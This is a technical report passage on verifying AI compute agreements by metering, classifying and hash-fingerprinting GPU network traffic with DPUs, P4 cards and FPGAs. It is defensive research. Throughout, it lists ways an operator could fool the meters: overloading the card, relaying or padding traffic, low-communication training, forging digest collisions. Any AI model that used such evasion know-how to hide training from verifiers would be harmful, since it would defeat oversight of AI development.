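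Wahlgren and colleagues tested their program Buddy, which must read the header of each small message and copy the message into a buffer with others for the same destination. They ran five scientific and data-processing applications over a 100 Gb/s link, with Buddy on the same processor as the application, on a second Intel processor, or on the eight Arm cores of a BlueField-3. The table gives each application's speed relative to its speed when it shared a processor with Buddy.

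| Application | Bytes loaded from memory per byte communicated | Buddy on a second Intel processor | Buddy on BlueField-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quicksilver (particle physics) | 72 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| Sparse matrix transpose | 2.3 | 1.51 | 1.40 |
| Histogram | 1.5 | 1.77 | 1.13 |
| Shortest paths in a graph | 0.56 | 1.68 | 0.99 |
| Counting triangles in a graph | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.83 |

BlueField-3 helped most when the application did a lot of local work for each byte it communicated. Quicksilver, for example, used only 0.1% of the link. The card either didn't help or slowed down the two applications that communicated most relative to their memory traffic, even though a faster processor sped up both. Training during a gradient exchange is more like those two applications than like Quicksilver.

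Sending messages of 16–32 KiB between cards instead of 4 KiB also made triangle counting up to 9.5 times faster. A meter on the fabric can't choose larger units, because packets reach it already cut to at most about 4 KB.

A compromise is for hardware to handle each packet and send software only a short notice of it. *SDR-RDMA* (2025) does this so that software can decide how to recover lost data. The sender turns each packet into a separate RDMA write with a 32-bit tag, which holds a message number and the packet's position in the message. The receiving card puts the payload directly into its final location and passes the tag to the datapath accelerator, where a thread records the packet's arrival in a table.

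The tests ran on BlueField-3 SuperNICs with 400 Gb/s RoCE links in NVIDIA's Israel-1 supercomputer. Sixteen accelerator threads handled up to 15 million notices a second, more than the 12 million packets a second that a full link carries with 4,096-byte payloads. The packets in this test carried 64 bytes, but the work per notice is the same for any packet size. With 32 threads, the notice rate was close to the packet rate of a 1.6 Tb/s link with 4,096-byte packets.

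A verifier could use such notices to record the number and timing of packets in each message without slowing large transfers, but messages smaller than 512 KiB ran slower than with standard RDMA. The verifier would also have to trust the sender's software, which writes the tags, and the operator would have to adopt the new transport.

### Competition for the card

A DPU in a working data centre usually has other jobs, such as storage, firewalls and encryption, which can slow a meter that works well alone. When Wahlgren and colleagues ran a memory-intensive program on one of BlueField-3's eight Arm cores and Buddy on the other seven, Buddy's performance dropped by 17%. Heavy traffic between the card and the server had no significant effect, which suggests that memory was the bottleneck.

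The card's special-purpose circuits complete tasks in order of arrival, so a small task can wait behind a long queue of large ones. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Astraea*, ran two programs on BlueField-3, one submitting 128 tasks of 8 KB and the other 256 tasks of 64 KB. Of the small tasks, 47.66% took more than twice their normal hardware time. Astraea splits large tasks into pieces and schedules the pieces between the small tasks. This cut the share of delayed small tasks to 14.84% and added less than 4% overhead when a program ran alone. The remaining delays would still be a problem for a meter that needed the encryption circuit to process live packets. Peng and colleagues also cite earlier work in which sharing a card cut one program's performance by 60%.

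The datapath accelerator's threads also share a cache. Chang and colleagues point out that a design that fits in it when running alone can fail when a second program starts. If the other program's data pushed a meter's table out of the cache, the meter could slow down as sharply as if the table had been too large. Running the meter on a separate core doesn't prevent this, but it does help with scheduling. In the key-value study, updating threads ran 14% slower when they shared a core with packet-handling threads, because the hardware prioritizes network events.

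A prover could use this competition to make a meter miss packets by starting a heavy storage job just before hidden training. A verifier should test the meter with every permitted service running at its maximum. The meter should also count in hardware the packets sent to software, so the verifier can compare that count with the number the software processed.

### Keeping most packets in hardware

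Software can do useful metering while most packets stay in the pipeline. In the simplest case, software on the Arm cores reads the hardware counters. Chang and colleagues describe a more selective approach, sifting, in which lightweight hardware checks pick out the few packets that need attention. Their example is detecting attacks that flood one destination from many sources. The embedded switch measures the traffic rate to each destination, and software counts the sources only where the rate is suspicious. When they ran their model on a recording of 30.6 million packets, 99.99% of the packets never left the switch.

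A verifier could use sifting to look for undeclared connections. The switch would have a rule for each declared pair of cards and send all other traffic to software. In an honest cluster, the software would have little traffic to inspect. If a prover disguised hidden traffic as part of a declared connection, the switch would not send it to software, and the verifier would need another method to find it.

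Software can also handle just the first packet of each connection. It records the addresses and the destination queue pair, checks them against a list, and installs a rule that keeps later packets in hardware. *TurboRetry* uses BlueField-3 for a related task, answering the opening packets of internet connections. This approach would slow training only slightly because a job sets up most of its connections once. If a card had 8,184 connections and each first packet took 10 µs, even handling them one at a time would take 82 ms over the whole job.

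However, switching from software to hardware can put packets out of order. On a full 400 Gb/s link, about 120 full-size packets arrive in 10 µs. If they wait in software while the new rule takes effect, later packets can overtake them in hardware, and a standard RoCE receiver will treat that as loss. The card can avoid this by forwarding the original packet immediately and giving software a copy. Some traffic will then get through before the check finishes, which matters for blocking but much less for counting.

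A third option is mirrored sampling, where the card copies a small share of packets to the Arm cores and forwards all the originals normally. If the card copies one packet in 1,000, a full link with 4,096-byte payloads produces about 12,000 copies a second, or 50 MB/s. That is less than 0.1% of BlueField-3's memory bandwidth, and the 16 cores would have nearly 3 million cycles for each copy, enough to examine the whole payload if the verifier wanted.

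Sampling one packet in a thousand measures total traffic far less accurately than a counter does. The 6 GB burst in Scher and Thiergart's example contains about 1.5 million full-size packets, so the sample would contain roughly 1,500, and an estimate of the total would have a typical error of about 2.6%. Sampling is better at revealing what kinds of traffic exist. The chance of missing a connection that sends *k* packets is 0.999 to the power *k*, or about 5% for 3,000 packets (12 MB). The selection should be random, because training traffic is repetitive and a sampler that took exactly every thousandth packet could keep hitting the same point in the pattern. The prover could also learn to predict and avoid a fixed sampling pattern.

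Software on the DPU could also meter transfer requests instead of packets. *Not A DPU in Name Only!* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cloud system in which programs ask software on the DPU to make RDMA transfers for them. The software decides which transfer goes next, and the card's circuits move the data directly from the server's memory. On BlueField-2 cards with a 200 Gb/s network, the system handled up to 30% more requests than a version that copied the data through the DPU, and cut latency by over 20%. The difference was small with few connections and grew as the card's copying circuit became overloaded.

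This arrangement helps a meter because each request includes a length and a destination. A full 400 Gb/s link carries only about 50,000 one-megabyte transfers a second. In one of Qi and colleagues' tests, a single BlueField-2 core handled about 110,000 requests a second, although those were not training traffic. The verifier would have to ensure that the server couldn't send requests straight to the card, as RDMA software normally does. Passing each request through the DPU's software would also add delay to the small messages in a collective.

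### Which card carries GPU traffic at 800 gigabits

A 400 Gb/s BlueField-3 SuperNIC has Arm cores on the card that carries the GPU traffic. NVIDIA's current 800 Gb/s designs separate the cores from that traffic. In a Vera Rubin compute tray, gradients go through ConnectX-9 cards, while BlueField-4 has its own link. The 800 Gb/s network that Araujo and colleagues tested used ConnectX-8 cards. NVIDIA describes BlueField-4 as the "infrastructure control plane", which keeps management separate from customers' workloads.

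Inline software on BlueField-4's Arm cores would therefore miss the gradients, however fast it ran. It could inspect traffic on BlueField-4's own link, such as data from storage. A verifier should meter that link too. BlueField-4 supports RoCE and direct transfers to GPU memory, so a prover could use the link as an extra 800 Gb/s route between GPUs.

The remaining place to run inline software is the datapath accelerator in the ConnectX cards. According to *SDR-RDMA*, ConnectX-8 has one. Separate ConnectX-9 cards probably do too, because BlueField-4, whose network hardware is a ConnectX-9, has an accelerator with 16 cores and 256 threads. An 800 Gb/s link delivers 24 million packets a second with 4,096-byte payloads. If the newer accelerators are at least as fast as BlueField-3's, they could process a short notice for every packet at that rate.

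Reading complete packets would be harder. BlueField-3's accelerator could reach 400 Gb/s only by keeping packets in the Arm cores' memory or the server's. A ConnectX card has no such Arm cores, so the packets would probably have to go to the server's memory, where the prover might alter them. If the hardware could cut each copy to its first 64 bytes, the copies would total only about 12 Gb/s, well below the 44 Gb/s that BlueField-3's accelerator can receive into its own memory.

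NVIDIA's datasheet doesn't specify whether BlueField-4, which manages the ConnectX-9 cards through Astra, can load programs into the cards' accelerators or stop the server from replacing those programs. If it can't, a metering program on the accelerators would depend on software that the prover controls.

No independent measurements of packet software on BlueField-4 seem to exist yet. The closest is a test of a Grace server by Wahlgren and colleagues, in which much of the received data still went through main memory. If BlueField-4 behaves the same way, the cache method from FlexiNS may not work on it.

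## Classifying traffic: which signals are enough and what hardware can read them

To tell training from inference, a verifier can start by measuring the rate at which data enters and leaves a group of servers. Other signals are harder to collect, but the verifier needs them when that rate is ambiguous or to find out which job the traffic belongs to.

### From byte totals to payload

Total volume is the easiest signal to collect because port counters already record it. Comparing bytes sent with bytes received adds information without requiring extra measurements. Servers that average gradients send about as much as they receive, while a server loading a model mostly receives.

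Recording which machines exchange data takes one counter for each pair. *Using P4 NICs for resilient scale-out GPU Interconnect* (Doddapaneni, 2025) notes that AI jobs usually have communication patterns fixed in advance. A verifier could look for rings of neighbours, or for groups in which every card sends to all the others. Independent copies of a finished model would produce neither pattern. A prover could hide a pair by relaying its traffic through a third server, but that server's traffic totals would then rise.

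Timing can reveal training because a job alternates between calculation and communication, so its bursts of traffic recur with every step. Khan and Moye (2025), in *A Study of Skews, Imbalances, and Pathological Conditions in LLM Inference Deployment*, argue that a DPU could timestamp every packet to within a microsecond. They also expect it to recognise the phases of inference from transfers inside the server, which come in large bursts while the model reads a prompt and are small and numerous while it writes the answer. They made no measurements, and the second idea is limited because PCIe connects devices point to point, so a card can normally observe only the transfers it takes part in.

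Regular timing is also easy to misread. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) applied three decision rules to traces of power use, which rises and falls with the same cycle of calculation and communication. All three rules classified an inference load as training when its requests rose and fell about once a second, and they also misclassified four other loads that only imitated training's rhythm. Two of the rules missed about half the traces from asynchronous training, in which accelerators don't all wait for each other. The study didn't measure network traffic, but a traffic classifier that relied on periodic bursts could make the same mistakes.

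Message length is the most useful RDMA header field, because repeated lengths are a sign of training. In Avesani and colleagues' example, each GPU in a ring of eight sends 14 chunks of 32 MB to the same neighbour at every update. If the software sends each chunk as one write, the same length recurs 14 times per step, a pattern that customer requests would rarely produce. The operation type is less useful, because training and inference can both use writes.

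Payload takes the most resources to read of any signal. One idea is to use its number format to tell training from inference, on the assumption that training needs more precise numbers. Scher and Thiergart consider this unreliable because developers have already trained large models with 8-bit numbers.

Even with IPsec, devices further along the route can read volume, addresses and timing. A meter inside the card that encrypts the packets can read everything, provided it processes them before encryption.

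| Signal | What the meter needs | Readable after IPsec? | How a prover could disguise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total volume | Port counters | Yes, slightly inflated | Train with a method that communicates less |
| Pairs of machines | A counter for each pair | Yes, unless gateways hide the original addresses | Relay traffic through other servers |
| Timing | Timestamps or frequent counter readings | Yes | Send filler traffic between bursts |
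| RDMA header fields | A parser for RoCE | No | Split or pad messages |
| Payload | Processing of every byte | No | Encrypt or re-encode the data in the GPUs |

### The July 2026 experiment

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested whether volume alone is enough to classify traffic. They used two servers, each with two A100 GPUs, connected by a 100 Gb/s link that carried ordinary network traffic without RDMA. The servers had no NVLink, so GPUs in the same server exchanged data over PCIe at about 32 GB/s. A small program on each server reported bytes and packets every 15 seconds, and most of the analysis used five-minute averages.

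One training run fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, and the other fine-tuned a mixture-of-experts model with 3.7 billion. Both used fully sharded training across all four GPUs. Traffic between the servers averaged 1 to 3 GB/s. Text inference with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model averaged about 10 kB/s, roughly 100,000 times less than the lowest training figure. But the Llama 2 model fitted inside one server, so the link probably carried little more than requests and answers.

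They also tested images and video, in case larger outputs made inference look like training. Generating one image every two seconds produced peaks of about 700 kB/s, far more than text summaries at the same request rate. Video produced less traffic than images because each clip needed much more calculation between transfers. All three stayed below 1 MB/s once the models had loaded.

When Sarbakysh and Moskvin switched the Llama 3.1 training to DiLoCo, the steady stream of about 2 GB/s gave way to occasional spikes of 150 to 200 MB/s, which an alert set at 1 MB/s easily caught. The average rate was also suspiciously high. At 2 GB/s, the ordinary run's 10 TB would take about 83 minutes to send. If the DiLoCo run lasted as long, its 100 GB would average 20 MB/s, about 2,000 times the text inference rate.

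A second alert triggered when a server sent more than 2 GB in an hour, to catch traffic that fell between readings. That averages 0.56 MB/s, a stricter limit than the first alert's. A server that generated images continuously at the 700 kB/s peak would send 2.5 GB in an hour and trigger it. The thresholds suited these workloads, but a verifier would have to recalculate them for a busy service.

During training, the monitor recorded about 2 GB/s and 100,000 packets a second, or 20 kB per packet, which is larger than any ordinary Ethernet packet. The monitor was probably counting the blocks that software hands to the card before the card cuts them into packets. A classifier that used packet sizes would need counts from the card itself.

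Even an honest operator breaks the limit when loading a model. At two bytes per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 GB, which would take 39 hours to load at 1 MB/s. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing infrequent bursts, judging totals over a longer period, or loading models through a server that the verifier trusts. A prover could use the bursts to hide an occasional synchronisation, although the verifier could check that the data moved in only one direction.

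They list several other weaknesses. The test used four GPUs and small models, which represent a production cluster poorly. The monitor covered only the main Ethernet card and PCIe, so it would have missed traffic on a management network. They also call this version "trivially spoofable" because the monitoring software ran on the prover's own servers.

The training methods they didn't test may matter more. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by generating answers and learning from their scores, is mostly inference with a little conventional training. Its servers would still need updated weights occasionally, and those transfers could resemble permitted model loading. LoRA, a fine-tuning method that changes only a small fraction of a model's weights, reduces the amount of gradient data servers exchange.

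The range of workloads was also narrow. For comparison, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), which classifies workloads from on-chip readings, used 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised, along with 40 inference workloads and 19 unrelated to machine learning. Nobody seems to have published a network study of similar breadth.

### When inference also fills the network

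The experiment kept its large text model inside one server, but AMD (2026) calls distributed inference "standard practice". Heavy traffic at individual network cards could therefore come from a legitimate inference service.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose measuring traffic at the boundary of the whole group of accelerators that runs one copy of a model. Traffic inside the group can be as heavy as the model needs, and only requests and answers have to cross the boundary.

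They estimate the difference for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. A group of 72 GPUs, each producing 10,000 tokens (pieces of text) per second at two bytes per token, would send about 1.4 MB/s in total. Training the same model in 10-second steps would move about 260 GB/s of gradients across the boundary, counting both directions, which is about 190,000 times as much.

Low-communication training would reduce that margin. Synchronising every 500 steps would cut the average to about 520 MB/s, still some 370 times the inference rate. With the 10,000-fold reduction that Scher and Thiergart considered, training would need only 26 MB/s, about 19 times the inference rate. A verifier could still tell training from inference, but the smaller gap would leave much less room for honest services with unusually large outputs. The estimated inference rate is also above the 1 MB/s threshold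 that worked in the experiment, so a threshold has to account for the group's size and output.

The boundary has to enclose every server that helps produce an answer, even when some servers read prompts and others write answers. Enclosing more servers accommodates more kinds of inference, but it also gives the prover more chips to train on without crossing the boundary.

If the boundary can be drawn this way, ordinary counters are enough to classify the traffic. A verifier needs more capable hardware to examine traffic inside a group or to separate a declared job from an undeclared one running on the same machines.

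### How a match-action pipeline classifies a packet

A match-action pipeline is a row of circuits that processes packets like a production line. Engineers commonly program it in P4, a language for describing what the hardware should read from a packet and do with it. A classifier for training traffic could work like this:

1. The parser reads the IP addresses, recognises RoCE by UDP port 4791 and extracts the operation and destination queue pair.
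2. A circuit hashes the addresses and queue pair and uses the result to find the connection's record.
3. The pipeline updates the record by adding to its byte total, noting the time and calculating the gap since the previous packet.
4. A table compares the updated values with ranges that the verifier has chosen and returns a class, such as "steady", "bursty" or "unknown".
5. An action adds the packet to that class's counter, marks it or copies it to software.

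Each stage does a fixed amount of work and then passes the packet on, so the pipeline can accept new packets at a constant rate. Fixing the work per stage is also the pipeline's main restriction, because the program can't loop through a list of earlier packets. Any data it keeps about a connection has to fit in a small record that each packet updates once.

Switch pipelines can also do only limited arithmetic. *FENIX* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual ones as able to add, subtract, shift bits and perform simple logic, but not to multiply, divide or handle fractions. Programmers can work around some of these limits. For example, a pipeline can update a running average of the gap between packets by adding one-eighth of the difference between the new gap and the old average, because dividing by eight only means shifting the number three bits. A neural network needs thousands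 of multiplications, which have no such shortcut.

Memory is less of a problem for a training fabric than for the internet because a training fabric has fewer connections. At the earlier figure of 8,184 connections per card, a pipeline serving eight cards would track about 65,000. At 32 bytes each, the records would take up 17 megabits. Tofino 2, the programmable switch chip Gao and colleagues used, has 200 megabits of ordinary table memory in each pipeline.

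### Switches, P4 cards and FPGA cards

Classifying traffic in switches would mean fewer devices to check. Doddapaneni estimates that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has 100,000 fabric cards but only about 1,200 switches. But packet spraying would leave each switch with an incomplete record. Suitable switches are also harder to buy now that Intel has discontinued its Tofino line. Gao and colleagues point to alternatives such as Broadcom's Trident 5, which has a built-in neural network for traffic analysis, but they say its public documentation lacks the details researchers would need to use it.

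A card has a record of all its own traffic, whatever route the packets take. AMD's Pollara 400 is the most relevant P4 example at 400 Gb/s because it carries the GPU traffic itself. *AMD Pensando Pollara 400 AI NIC Architecture and Application* (Chu, 2025) describes a pipeline with a parser, eight stages and a final circuit that reassembles the packet. Each stage has an engine that looks up table entries, and four small processors that act on them. Unlike the stages of a typical switch, these processors can multiply and branch. Circuits next to the memory can add to as many as eight counters in one operation.

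AMD also wrote the card's RDMA transport in P4. Chu's code samples read the operation field and congestion marks and keep state for each connection, which covers much of what a header classifier would need.

It is less clear how much capacity the transport leaves for a classifier. If each packet occupied one of a stage's four processors, that processor would have 336 ns per packet on a full 400 Gb/s link with 4,096-byte payloads. Chu gives no clock speed, so this can't be converted into a number of instructions, and the transport needs part of that time. *AI Networking Built for Scale* (AMD, 2026) reports that Salina, AMD's P4-programmable DPU for the network that connects users and storage to the cluster, averaged 117 million packets a second in the company's own test. That rate would be enough for both directions of a 400 Gb/s link with 1,024-byte payloads, but not for a flood of 64-byte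 writes. The test doesn't establish what Pollara could do with a classifier added.

For 800 Gb/s links, AMD offers the Vulcano 800, which uses its third generation of P4 engines. AMD's design provides up to 2.4 Tb/s per GPU, which takes three such cards, so a verifier would have to combine the records from all three. AMD's evidence that Vulcano speeds up training comes from simulations, none of which involve classifying traffic. Broadcom's 800 Gb/s Thor Ultra also has what ServeTheHome calls "P4-like programmable engines". With any of these cards, a verifier would have to find out whether outsiders can add a program and how to confirm which program is running.

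A field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits can be rearranged after manufacture, offers the most freedom because a designer can give a classifier its own multipliers and memory. Its weakness is speed. *SCENIC*, an open-source FPGA card by Ramhorst, Heer and colleagues (2026), runs at 200 Gb/s, where a packet with a 4,096-byte payload arrives every 167 ns, or about every 65 clock cycles. The same circuit would have 33 cycles between packets at 400 Gb/s and about 16 at 800 Gb/s. A calculation can take longer than that if the circuit can start on a new packet before finishing the last. MangoBoost advertises an FPGA card at up to 400 Gb/s, but Ramhorst and colleagues caution that some of its listed features may not be in the shipped product.

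The Arm cores in FlexiNS handled every packet header at 400 Gb/s by dividing the packets among them, so embedded processor cores can be fast enough to read headers. Ramhorst and colleagues argue that the time limit effectively rules out such cores for work on every packet. Their argument is too broad for reading headers, but it is stronger against running a complex model on each packet.

### What existing classifiers have achieved

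Gao and colleagues' FENIX combines a Tofino 2 switch with an FPGA on one circuit board. The switch records the length of each packet and the gap before it, keeping the last nine values for each connection. It sends some of these records to the FPGA, at a rate the FPGA can handle, and a small neural network there returns a class. The switch stores the class and applies it to later packets. Until the class arrives, the switch uses a simple decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that fits in its tables.

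They tested it on two public collections of internet traffic, one with seven kinds of encrypted activity, such as chat and video streaming, and one with 12 kinds of malicious and ordinary software. They report macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms and gives each class equal weight. FENIX's versions scored 0.87 to 0.91 on the encrypted traffic and 0.84 to 0.91 on the software. Two earlier systems that ran only decision trees in the switch scored 0.58 to 0.74. A third, which ran a heavily simplified neural network in the switch, scored 0.86 on the encrypted traffic and 0.81 on the software.

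The scores barely changed when Gao and colleagues increased the traffic until it filled the test server's 400 Gb/s card. Their terabit results come from a simulator, where the score fell by about 13% at the largest scale. The neural network takes an average of 1.2 µs to classify a record according to their text, but 2.3 µs according to their latency chart.

A verifier who only collects evidence may not need microsecond answers, which matter mainly for a device that has to block traffic immediately. FlowLens, an older system in the same comparison, gathers statistics in the switch and classifies them on an ordinary processor. It took a few milliseconds but scored 0.87 and 0.91, about as well as FENIX.

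FENIX's features would also need changing for a training fabric. Most packets in a large RDMA transfer have the same length, so length is little help in classifying them. On a full 400 Gb/s link, nine large packets pass in 0.75 µs, while the rhythm of training takes seconds to appear. The record would need to hold totals over longer intervals, such as the bytes sent in each of the last nine 100-millisecond periods. This would be easier for the hardware, which would need to classify each connection only a few times a second.

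*RoCE BALBOA* (Heer, Ramhorst and colleagues, 2025) is closer to a training fabric because it processes RDMA packets, using a card built on an FPGA with a 100 Gb/s link. While the main circuits process a packet's headers, a neural network examines a copy of its payload in 64-byte pieces, taking 44 ns for each. The header processing takes longer than that, so the inspection didn't reduce throughput or add noticeable delay.

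The network looked for executable programs hidden among data files. It caught 97.83% of packets that contained only a program and 89.35% of cases where the program was part of a larger message. Telling gradients apart from the intermediate values of inference would be a different and probably harder problem, since both are arrays of numbers. The card's circuits accept 64 bytes per tick of a 250 MHz clock, or 128 Gb/s, so a 400 Gb/s link would need four copies running in parallel. One copy uses about 4% of the FPGA's logic, so space would be less of an obstacle than link speed.

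The card can also record all RDMA packets in both directions at 100 Gb/s, with or without their payloads. A verifier could use these recordings to collect the labelled examples of training and inference needed to build a classifier for fabric traffic.

SCENIC's firewall, which detects many servers sending to one, classifies traffic in a simpler way. The FPGA groups traffic by source subnet (a block of network addresses), so each class matches a pod of servers. Arm cores on the same chip read the totals at intervals and decide what to do. This could suit a verifier who measures traffic between groups of accelerators, provided the operator assigns addresses by group and can't forge them. Ramhorst and colleagues describe the firewall but don't report how accurately it classifies traffic.

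Classifiers on BlueField-3's Arm cores have so far done less at high speed. *SmartTC* (Hu, Hei and colleagues, 2025) uses 10 cores to collect the first packets of each connection and forward everything else, and an eleventh to prepare the data. The classification runs on a GPU in the server, because the three models tested took about eight or nine times as long on the DPU, where the fastest needed 4.9 milliseconds. Throughput reached about 94 Gb/s over a 100 Gb/s switch, the same as without the classifier.

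SmartTC did worse on delay, adding 6.5 µs on an idle network and 14.6 µs on a full one. Both are far above the 0.8 µs per message allowed in the earlier example of fully sharded training. Looking only at the first packets also suits internet traffic better than training, because an RDMA connection can last for the whole job. A prover could begin with harmless transfers and start training once the classifier has classified the connection.

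A lighter model can run on the DPU itself. GSPN, GBS and colleagues (2026) classified encrypted traffic from header features on BlueField-3's Arm cores, using a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. It was up to 90% accurate and took less than 30 µs. At that speed, one core could classify about 33,000 records a second, enough to check each of 8,184 connections four times a second. The core couldn't keep up with the 12 million large packets a second on a full 400 Gb/s link, so the card's hardware would have to summarise the traffic first.

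| System | Hardware and link speed in tests | Test traffic | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FENIX | Tofino 2 switch with FPGA; up to 400 Gb/s, higher speeds simulated | Encrypted internet traffic; malware | Macro-F1 of 0.84–0.91 | 1.2 or 2.3 µs to classify |
| RoCE BALBOA | FPGA card, 100 Gb/s | RDMA payloads with hidden programs | 97.83% of whole packets detected, 89.35% of partial cases | 44 ns per 64 bytes |
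| SCENIC firewall | FPGA card, 200 Gb/s design | None reported | Not reported | About 0.3 µs for the Arm cores to read one value |
| SmartTC | BlueField-3 and a server GPU, 100 Gb/s | Generated internet-style traffic | Not reported | 6.5–14.6 µs added to live traffic |
| Random forest by GSPN and colleagues | BlueField-3 Arm cores, speed not reported | Encrypted traffic, dataset not named | Up to 90% | Under 30 µs to classify |

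## Fingerprinting the content of traffic

Counting and classifying traffic do not show exactly which data crossed a link, so a prover could declare one training run and carry out another of the same size, with the same byte totals, message lengths and timing. To rule this out, a verifier needs a fingerprint of the content to compare later with the data that the declared job should have sent.

Cankaya's system overview sets out the procedure for links between a data centre and the outside world:

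1. A device on the link hashes the payloads of each group of packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
2. The prover keeps the data, or enough information to regenerate it, and a list of which hashes belong to which job.
3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The prover enters the matching data into an isolated group of computers inside its own data centre.
4. Those computers hash the data again, compare the results with the log, and rerun the declared computation to check that it produces the same data.

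The verifier never receives the data itself, and the prover can't predict which records it will have to explain. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however large the log is.

Step 2 is much harder on the AI fabric. A full 400 Gb/s link carries 4.3 petabytes a day in each direction, far too much to keep, so the prover would have to regenerate the data exactly. GPUs round their results after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last bits, and therefore the hash. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), inference on NVIDIA hardware can be reproduced exactly without slowing it down. The operator has to record details such as the GPU model, the exact weights, how it divided the model between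 GPUs and which requests it processed together. The result covers only inference, and it excludes software that lets threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. For training, the prover would also need to record the order in which each collective added its gradients.

The packets in a rerun also have to match those in the original run. On a RoCE network, the rerun would probably produce different memory addresses and sequence numbers, so the device should hash only the payload. It also needs to detect resent packets, which would otherwise appear in the log twice.

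### Hashes and keyed tags

A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into a digest of fixed length. The same input always gives the same digest, but nobody can feasibly recover the input from the digest or find two inputs with the same digest. Packets already carry checksums, but it is feasible to find two inputs with the same checksum. In an example from Amodo Design that uses CRC32, the type of checksum in Ethernet, someone who changes a transfer from 1,000 to 9,000 can restore the original checksum by altering six characters of padding.

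A keyed tag works like a hash but also uses a secret key. Nobody can produce or check a tag without the key. If only the verifier's device holds the key, the prover can't forge log entries or prepare two payloads with the same tag. Two of the fastest candidates, AES-GMAC and SipHash, are keyed, while SHA-256 and SHA-3 are ordinary hashes.

However, a secret key conflicts with another safeguard. In Cankaya's design, the prover receives a copy of every hash that leaves the verifier's device and recalculates it, to make sure the device isn't smuggling out secrets disguised as hashes. The prover can't do this without the key. As a compromise, the verifier could change the key every hour and then reveal the old one, so the prover could check the tags afterwards.

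Ordinary hashes avoid that problem but let the verifier guess the content. A language model's answer may leave the data centre one token at a time, and there are only about 200,000 possible tokens, so the verifier could hash every one in advance and look up the matches. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a single specialised chip could work out plausible sequences of up to about seven tokens within a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing about 100 packets together. Gradients vary far more than short pieces of text, so guessing is less of a threat on the fabric.

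### How long the digests must be, and how much space they take

A digest of *b* bits has *N* = 2^*b* possible values. If digests behave like random numbers, the expected number of packets before two different ones share a digest is

√(π*N*/2)

With 64-bit fingerprints, the first accidental match is expected after about 5.4 billion packets, which a full 400 Gb/s link carries in seven and a half minutes if each payload is 4,096 bytes. One accidental match would hardly help a cheat, but a prover who knew the fingerprint function could deliberately find matches in a similar number of attempts, which would take an ordinary computer minutes.

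| Digest | First collision expected, 4,096-byte payloads | First collision expected, minimum frames | Log per day, 4,096-byte payloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 7.5 minutes | 9 seconds | 8.3 TB |
| 128 bits | 61,000 years | 1,200 years | 16.5 TB |
| 256 bits | Over 10²⁴ years | Over 10²² years | 33 TB |

These figures are for one direction of one link. Amodo Design concludes that digests need at least 128 bits, which is enough to guard against accidental collisions and, with a secret key, against deliberate ones by a prover. Without a key, 128 bits is too short, because a prover could find a collision in about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ attempts. At the 200 trillion hashes a second that Cankaya and colleagues assume for a Bitcoin-mining chip, that would take 32 hours. A real search would be slower because payloads are longer than the inputs these chips handle, but an unkeyed log should still use 256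 bits.

At 16.5 TB a day per link, a cluster with 1,024 links would produce 17 PB of 128-bit digests a day in each direction. A reader pointed out in a comment on Amodo Design's notebook that the verifier doesn't need to keep a digest for every packet. The prover must have the original data to answer a challenge anyway, so the device can combine the digests into chains or trees and keep only the final value.

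In a chain, the device hashes each packet's digest together with the previous result. If it saved one 32-byte value a second, the log for a link would shrink to 2.8 MB a day. But checking any packet would mean reproducing everything sent in that second, up to 50 GB. A tree combines digests in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single digest, the root, remains. To prove that a packet was part of a second's traffic, the prover then needs only the packet and about 24 other digests.

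Chains also depend on packet order. Packets from two connections sharing a link might interleave differently on every run, so a verifier would need a separate chain for each connection. For the earlier figure of 8,184 connections per card, storing every chain's current value would take only 262 kB.

Cankaya lists the number of packets per hash as an open question. Cankaya and colleagues use two extremes to show the trade-off between storage and the work needed to answer a challenge. Hashing every packet separately creates the largest log, but leaves the prover the least to reproduce when the verifier challenges a hash. If one hash covers a month of traffic, the log needs almost no storage, but the prover would have to reproduce the whole month's work to answer one challenge.

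### Amodo Design's benchmarks

In July 2026, Amodo Design published tests of several hash functions on a BlueField-3 B3240 and on a server with a 32-core, 64-thread AMD EPYC 9354P processor. The first tests hashed data already in memory, with no network traffic. On the server, one version of SipHash with a 128-bit output exceeded 400 Gb/s at every packet size. BLAKE3, an unkeyed hash designed for large inputs, did so only for packets above about 4 KiB.

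On BlueField-3, neither the 16 Arm cores nor the encryption circuit reached 400 Gb/s. Amodo Design gave the circuit each packet as data to authenticate, with nothing to encrypt, so its only useful output was an AES-GMAC tag. Throughput levelled off near 162 Gb/s at every packet size. Amodo Design attributes this to memory bandwidth, because the circuit reads each packet from the card's memory and writes it back with the tag. But one read and one write at 162 Gb/s add up to 324 Gb/s, about two thirds of the 480 Gb/s of mixed reads and writes that Chen and colleagues found BlueField-3 could sustain, so something else in that path may also be slowing the circuit.

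The card's inline encryption, which NVIDIA rates at the full 400 Gb/s, doesn't help fingerprint traffic because software never receives the authentication tag. Even if it did, the tag would be hard to reproduce because the IPsec calculation includes each packet's sequence number, so identical data sent twice gets different tags. BlueField-3 also has no circuit for SHA hashes. BlueField-2 has one, but its network links reach only 200 Gb/s.

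The last tests used live traffic. A second server generated packets and sent them to the first, where a BlueField-3 worked as an ordinary network card and the server's processor hashed the payloads.

| Packet size | Traffic received | Algorithms that kept up |
|---|---|---|
| 64 bytes | Well below 400 Gb/s, because the generator was too slow | None |
| 128 bytes | Slightly more than with 64 bytes | None |
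| 512 bytes | Much closer to 400 Gb/s | None; Amodo Design thinks 64 physical cores might be enough |
| 1,500 bytes | Close to 400 Gb/s | SipHash with 48 threads, AES-GMAC with 63 |
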